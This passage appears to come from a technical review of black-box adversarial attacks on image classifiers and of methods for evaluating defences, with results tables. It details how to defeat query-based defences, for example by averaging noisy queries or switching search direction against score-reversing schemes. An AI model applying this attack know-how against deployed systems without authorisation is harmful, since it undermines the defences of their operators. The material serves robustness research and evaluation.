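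On undefended ImageNet models with a perturbation limit of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images for ResNet-50 and 98.9% for Inception-v3. HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% and 23.7% in the same tests, though these figures may reflect a faulty implementation of the attack.

Chen and Gu also propose RayS as a way to detect models that only look robust. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models from published defences, all trained for robustness, at ε = 0.031. The table gives accuracies in per cent. PGD ran for 100 steps.

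| Training method | Clean | PGD | Square | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

For the first two models, RayS did slightly worse than PGD, as expected of an attack that uses only labels. For the other three, it lowered accuracy by 18 to 28 points more than PGD did. These three models look the most robust under PGD but the least robust under RayS. Chen and Gu attribute this to PGD and Square Attack following a loss, which may be a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary directly.

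HopSkipJump also measures distance, but it was too weak to be very useful in this test. All five models scored between 66.6% and 76.8% against it, and plain adversarial training ranked first.

RayS is limited to the ℓ∞ norm and, as Debenedetti and colleagues found, is poor at making very small changes. Researchers have since published several faster methods. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents two attacks, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, and reports that they beat 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) concentrates on attacks that use very few queries. It argues that older attacks often start in directions far from the boundary, which are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries.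 *GuidedRay* (2026) searches for better directions in targeted attacks.

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the models, settings and rival methods used to evaluate it. Cinà and colleagues complain that, as a result, each new gradient-based attack appears to outperform the last. A researcher who wants to use a newer label-only attack should still test it alongside RayS on the undefended model, at the threshold and budget planned for the defence.

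### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines Square Attack with three attacks that use the gradient: two versions of APGD, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. On RobustBench, it reduces an undefended ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy at 4/255. NES left the same network with 61.2%, so it was missing adversarial images. The comparison can't show how much of NES's shortfall comes from poor tuning and how much from having no gradient.

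AutoAttack's result is less reliable on a defended model. Pintor and colleagues ran the two versions of APGD separately on several defences. Against defensive distillation, one left the model with 99% accuracy and the other with 0%. Against a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG, they had to make the adversarial images on the undefended network and transfer them, and the model kept 51% and 70% accuracy. An attack that took account of the compression reduced accuracy to about 1%.

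RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks do. The flag catches some faulty evaluations, but Pintor and colleagues warn that it will miss others, because black-box attacks have a harder task.

### Planting an adversarial image

All these comparisons leave room for doubt when the attack turns to the defended model, because nobody knows how many adversarial images it has. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get round this by altering the defended model so that at least one adversarial image must exist. For each test picture, they do the following:

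1. Make many slightly changed copies of the picture. Most are well inside the limit, and one or more are exactly at distance ε.
2. Pass the copies through the defended model, stopping before its last layer, and record the numbers that the last layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, 0 for the original picture and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at distance ε. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the picture.
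4. Run the attack from the defence paper on this two-label model, starting from the original picture.

The copies at distance ε are within the limit and have a different label, so they are adversarial images by construction. If the attack finds none, the model's robustness can't be the reason. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

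The researcher also tries random changes, using about as many as the attack has queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong. The researcher can make it harder by adding more inner copies or by moving the boundary closer to the planted images. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack passes, and an attack that never passes has failed the test.

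Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed the test. All 13 concerned defences that other attacks could break, so this result measures how often the test detects flawed evaluations, not how common weak attacks are.

One defence, which nobody had broken before, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack found the planted images only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues saw in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted image and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

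The test missed two bad evaluations. In the first, the attack pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the two-label model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the second, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

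A failed test doesn't make an attack useless, either. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95 themselves.

The method needs only an attack to run and a last layer to replace, so it should work for black-box attacks. With PuriDefense, the researcher would keep the purifiers and all of the ResNet-50 except its last layer. Because PuriDefense chooses purifiers at random, a planted image might get a different label on each query. The researcher would therefore have to train the new layer on many passes and check that the planted images keep their label.

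The attack could also fail because 2,500 queries are too few, since a planted image may be harder to find than the adversarial images around an ordinary picture. Running the same test on the undefended ResNet-50 would help separate the causes. If HopSkipJump found the planted images there but not behind the purifiers, the purifiers would be interfering with the attack. If it found them in neither case, the budget, the settings or the difficulty of the test would be more likely explanations.

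### Warning signs during an attack

Pintor and colleagues define six indicators to look for in the record of an attack, each a sign of one known type of failure. They designed the indicators for gradient-based attacks, but several need only the scores or labels that a black-box attacker receives. The last two columns of the table follow from the indicators' definitions.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Score-based attacks | Label-only attacks |
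|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | No | No |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Yes | Only by counting label changes |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial image but returned a different, correctly classified one | Yes | Yes |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total fall in the loss came in the last ten steps | Yes, over a longer period | Yes, with distance instead of loss |
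| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the target | Only with a substitute | Only with a substitute |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | Yes | Tests only the starting image |

The ten-step window suits PGD, which normally makes some progress at every step. In Square Attack, most random squares make no difference, so ten unsuccessful trials in a row are normal, and the last tenth of the query budget would be a more sensible window. NES has a rough equivalent of the first indicator. If the model returns identical scores for both images in every pair of probes, the estimated gradient is zero, probably because rounding has removed the probe.

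A randomised defence such as PuriDefense would probably trigger the second indicator, since its scores can change even when the image doesn't. The usual remedy is to average several answers, which uses up queries.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences, most of which they knew to have faulty evaluations. Each of the original attacks triggered at least one indicator. Fixing the problems reduced the reported accuracies from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy.

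Pintor and colleagues then ran the two versions of APGD on six recent robust models. On every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. The published accuracies of these models may therefore be too high, although ten images is a small sample. They also caution that an attack that triggers no warnings can still be weaker than another.

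### How low the undefended accuracy should be

Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to verify that attacks succeed on the undefended model, but don't say how often they should succeed. A fixed cutoff, such as 10% accuracy, would be simple to apply but would reject some useful experiments. An attack that leaves the undefended model with 30% accuracy can still show a 40-point improvement if the defence keeps clean accuracy high. Researchers could also meet any cutoff by raising the perturbation threshold until every model failed, with or without a defence.

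A better standard depends on what the paper claims. Let Δ be the smallest improvement that would support the claim, and m the margin of error on the difference between the two models. The largest measurable gain, which is the defended model's clean accuracy C(g) minus the undefended model's accuracy under attack R_A(f), should be at least Δ + m. The undefended accuracy then has to satisfy

R_A(f) ≤ C(g) − Δ − m.

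For PuriDefense on ImageNet, C(g) is 66.7% and m is about 3 points. The table shows how low the undefended model's accuracy would have to be to support each of three possible claims, and which of the five attacks were strong enough after 2,500 queries.

| Claimed improvement | Highest acceptable undefended accuracy | Attacks that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 58.7% | SimBA, Square |
| 20 points | 43.7% | Square |
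| 50 points | 13.7% | Square |

NES, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump couldn't reliably show an improvement of even 5 points.

The researcher should choose Δ before running the attack on the defended model. Apart from chance, an observed gain can't exceed the largest measurable gain, so using the observed gain as Δ would make a weak attack look adequate. For example, PuriDefense gained nothing under HopSkipJump, so Δ would be zero, and an attack that left almost no room to measure an improvement would still pass.

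If both models score near 50% on separate samples, the margin of error on the difference between their scores, m, is about 14 points with 100 images, 4.4 with 1,000 and 3.1 with 2,000. A paper that tests only 100 images therefore needs a much stronger attack or a much larger claimed improvement.

If no known attack meets the standard within the defender's budget and threshold, the paper can't claim the improvement in accuracy, but it can still report how many more queries an attacker needs because of the defence.

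Meeting the standard doesn't prove that the attack works on the defended model. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ADP gained 34.4 of a possible 72.5 points over the undefended network under the one-step attack FGSM, but only 12.2 under the stronger BIM.

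## Why breaking the undefended model is not enough

In ImageNet tests by Fu and colleagues, Square Attack cut the accuracy of an undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% in 2,500 queries. With the same settings, the network kept 73.4% accuracy when they added AAA-linear, a defence that alters the scores the model returns. The attack would pass any strength check based on the undefended model. But when Fu and colleagues changed how the attack responds to the scores, the defended network's accuracy fell to 22.2%.

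AAA-linear never changes the predicted label. If f is the undefended model and g the defended one, g(x) = f(x) for every image x, so an altered image that fools one also fools the other. The two models therefore have exactly the same accuracy under the best possible attack:

R*(g) = R*(f).

The entire 71.8-point gain under the standard attack comes from adversarial images that the attack failed to find, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The defence causes this failure, so it can't show up in the undefended row. The planted-image test of Zimmermann and colleagues might detect it, because the researcher runs that test with the defence in place.

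### Random noise and repeated queries

NES and Square Attack depend on small differences between scores, which random noise and PuriDefense can hide.

Suppose two NES probes with σ = 0.001 have true margins of 0.698 and 0.702, giving a slope of −2. If the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each margin, the error in their difference is typically 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. Dividing by 2σ, or 0.002, gives an error of about 35 in the slope, so the attacker gets its sign wrong 48% of the time.

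When its readings are noisy, Square Attack accepts some harmful changes and rejects some useful ones. It also compares each new change with the lowest reading so far, so one unusually low reading may make it reject real improvements long afterwards.

The attacker can average the answers to k identical queries, which divides the noise by √k. This method is called expectation over transformation. Tramèr and colleagues describe the white-box version, which averages gradients over several random draws.

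The table shows the effect of averaging when a change lowers the true margin from 0.70 to 0.69 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker submits the old and new images k times each.

| Repeats (k) | Typical error in the difference | Chance of recognising the improvement | Comparisons in 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 56% | 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 67% | 125 |
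| 25 | 0.014 | 76% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 92% | 12 |

Averaging 100 repeats makes each comparison ten times as precise but leaves the attacker with only 12 comparisons, so it helps most when the budget is large.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at ε = 0.05. The first two columns of success rates below come from that test. The last column comes from their main experiment on the same type of network, where the attack made up to 10,000 queries without averaging.

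| Defence | 1,000 steps, one query each | 1,000 steps, ten queries each | 10,000 steps, one query each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| Random noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Boundary Defense | 56.5% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Randomized Feature Defense | 58.9% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

For the same number of steps, averaging raises the success rate by 13 to 26 points against the three older defences. But it uses ten times as many queries, and using those queries for extra steps instead works about as well, and better against random noise. The last column uses a different sample of images, so gaps of 3 or 4 points mean little. Some of the successes in that column may also be luck, because the model may return a wrong label at random on any extra step.

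In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) usually counted an attack as successful only if the combined prediction from many passes through the defended model was wrong, which reduced the role of luck. They started from adversarially trained networks, so the right baseline is the same network without the randomness. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they averaged the results of 50 queries at every step of Square Attack and allowed up to 500,000 queries per image.

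The network kept 36.1% accuracy without randomness, 46.1% with random noise and 49.8% when the defence rotated each image by a random angle. When a single pass decided attack success, accuracy fell to 37.4% with noise and 39.0% with rotation. With random cropping, it fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, almost ten points below the network without randomness. Against this very patient attacker, most of the benefit of randomness came from combining the passes.

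Ali and colleagues also argue that random noise is much more vulnerable to 50 repeats than to ten. But they used different networks for the two settings, so the results don't show how much the extra repeats helped.

### Scores that mislead the search

AAA, the defence proposed in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), needs no randomness. In the linear version, as Fu and colleagues describe it, the defender replaces the true margin L with

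reported margin = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where τ is a fixed interval and ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. If a change lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the attacker sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change. The label still changes when the true margin falls below zero, exactly as it did before.

An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for higher reported margins instead. The sine version of AAA counters this by making the reported margin fall in some stretches and rise in others as the true margin falls, so an attacker who always moves in one direction gets stuck. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. get around this by making the attack change direction when it stops making progress.

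Dashtbani and colleagues report an improvement of "more than 35%" against the sine version, meaning percentage points. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, a relative increase of 78%. A version of the attack that changed direction sooner reached 74.9%, so even an adaptive attack needs tuning.

Fu and colleagues tested the same idea on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent after up to 2,500 queries at ε = 0.05.

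| Network | Square Attack | Undefended | AAA-linear | AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 52.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | Changing direction | 5.9 | 22.2 | 36.8 |
| RegNet-Y | Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 |
| RegNet-Y | Changing direction | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| MaxViT-T | Standard | 15.1 | 91.9 | 70.5 |
| MaxViT-T | Changing direction | 39.1 | 40.6 | 56.3 |

The standard attack is stronger on all three undefended networks and weaker on all six defended ones. A researcher who kept whichever version did the most damage to the undefended model would choose the wrong one for the defended model every time. Tuning on the undefended model helps find faults in the code, but the attack needs tuning again on the defended model.

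The gain against AAA-sine is smaller here than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the query budget was too small. The successful adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 took 2,946 queries on average, more than Fu and colleagues allowed.

More queries don't always help, though. Fu and colleagues prove this for a randomised version of their own Dashed Line Defense, in which the reported margin follows one of two branches, with probability p of the branch that falls with the true margin. If no step can change the true margin by more than s, and the attack starts from a margin of at least τ, the standard search succeeds with probability at most

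p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋,

even with unlimited queries. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and s = 0.3, this is about 1 in 500,000. The defence removes no adversarial images, yet a plot of accuracy against queries would level off near its starting value. In practice, Square Attack broke 28% of the images on the defended WideResNet-50, so the theorem's assumptions can't hold for many of them.

Random Logit Scaling also leaves the predicted label unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same random number m raises the ratio of any two class probabilities to the power m. If the top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, their ratio of 2 becomes about 1.4 when m = 0.5 and 1,024 when m = 10. It never falls below 1, so the ranking stays the same. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not protect against decision-based attacks.

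### Attacks that fail on adversarially trained models

An attack can also be much weaker on a defended model when the defence uses no randomness or false scores. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks, which make the attack images using a substitute network called a surrogate. Square Attack and SignFlip, which needs only labels, used only queries. BASES and TREMBA used both surrogates and queries.

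All but two of the attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images for the ordinary network, but none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one. Part of this drop occurs because adversarial training removes many adversarial images. AutoAttack's success rate gives an idea of how many remain, so the last column divides each attack's success rate on the adversarially trained network by AutoAttack's.

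| Attack | Success on ordinary network | Success on adversarially trained network | Relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | – | 43.8% | 100% |
| Square | – | 16.1% | 37% |
| SignFlip | 40% or less | 4.3% | 10% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 8% |
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 7% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 6% |

The table omits Square Attack's result on the ordinary network because the paper reports the same figure, 79%, for two different settings. Square Attack's 16.1% on the adversarially trained network is close to the 18.6% calculated from the PuriDefense table.

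BASES broke most images on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained one it broke only about a sixteenth as many as AutoAttack did. The query budget can't explain much of this, because BASES and TREMBA still did far worse on the adversarially trained network even with four times as many queries.

The choice of surrogate matters more. Djilani and colleagues also ran BASES with surrogates trained for robustness. This lowered its success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%, but raised it from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L, a large defended network that does very well on RobustBench. As with the two versions of Square Attack, the option that worked better on the undefended model was less effective on the defended one.

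Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a strong basic defence for systems that outsiders can only query. That conclusion is fair for these attacks at a perturbation limit of 4/255. But at a limit of 0.05, Ali and colleagues used Square Attack to cut a similar ResNet-50's accuracy from 61.6% to 9.8%, with up to 100,000 queries per image.

An attack that has succeeded only on ordinary networks may therefore miss most of the adversarial images on a robust one. Researchers can check for this by also testing the attack on an adversarially trained model with a known accuracy under AutoAttack, as Guo and colleagues did. If that model's accuracy is much higher under the black-box attack than under AutoAttack, a new defence's high score under the same black-box attack is weak evidence of robustness. This second check wouldn't show how well the attack works when a defence adds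 noise or alters scores.

### Designing an attack for the defence

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke thirteen defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

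The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't automate this work. They have to find out which part of each defence stops the attack, then design a new attack to get past it.

One of their recommendations is to use a consistent loss, one where a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Without it, even a perfect search can end at the wrong image. AAA exploits this problem deliberately. The attacker uses the reported margin to measure progress, but AAA makes the margin rise and fall regardless of whether the image is closer to fooling the model.

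Dashtbani and colleagues designed a new attack for AAA but tested their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, with averaging, a standard method. Averaging doesn't use the fact that Random Logit Scaling applies the same multiplier to every class in an answer. They assume the attacker sees the scaled logits, so comparing the logits within one answer might cancel the multiplier without repeated queries. This comparison would need testing, but an evaluation that leaves it out can't establish how well the defence resists an attacker who understands how it works.

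### Raising the cost of an attack

The thirteen defences were all claimed to withstand white-box attackers. A company that lets outsiders see only a model's answers may want only a defence that makes attacks take more queries. Dashtbani and colleagues justify Random Logit Scaling partly on these grounds. They concede that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness, but argue that the extra queries would make the attack more expensive and easier to detect.

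This is a legitimate aim, and AAA partly achieves it. On the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on every image in 115 queries on average. The adaptive attack on AAA-sine took 2,946, about 26 times as many, and still failed on 19% of images.

A defence that never changes the label can't slow down a label-only attack. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the label-only attack RayS needed a median of 296 queries and Square Attack needed 11. AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Random Logit Scaling never change the label, so if the attacker can switch to RayS, they can't raise the median number of queries above about 27 times the undefended 11. This limit doesn't apply to random noise or PuriDefense, which can change the label.

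A company could stop score-based attacks by returning only labels. The main reason to alter the scores instead is that some customers need them, so the altered scores have to remain useful. One measure of their usefulness is calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, AAA-sine reduced this error from 0.027 to 0.022, while Random Logit Scaling with multipliers up to 1,000 raised it to 0.045. The ResNet-18 mislabels 4.5% of images, so assigning 100% confidence to every answer would give the same calibration error. With multipliers up to 1,000, customers probably learn little more from the scores than from the label.
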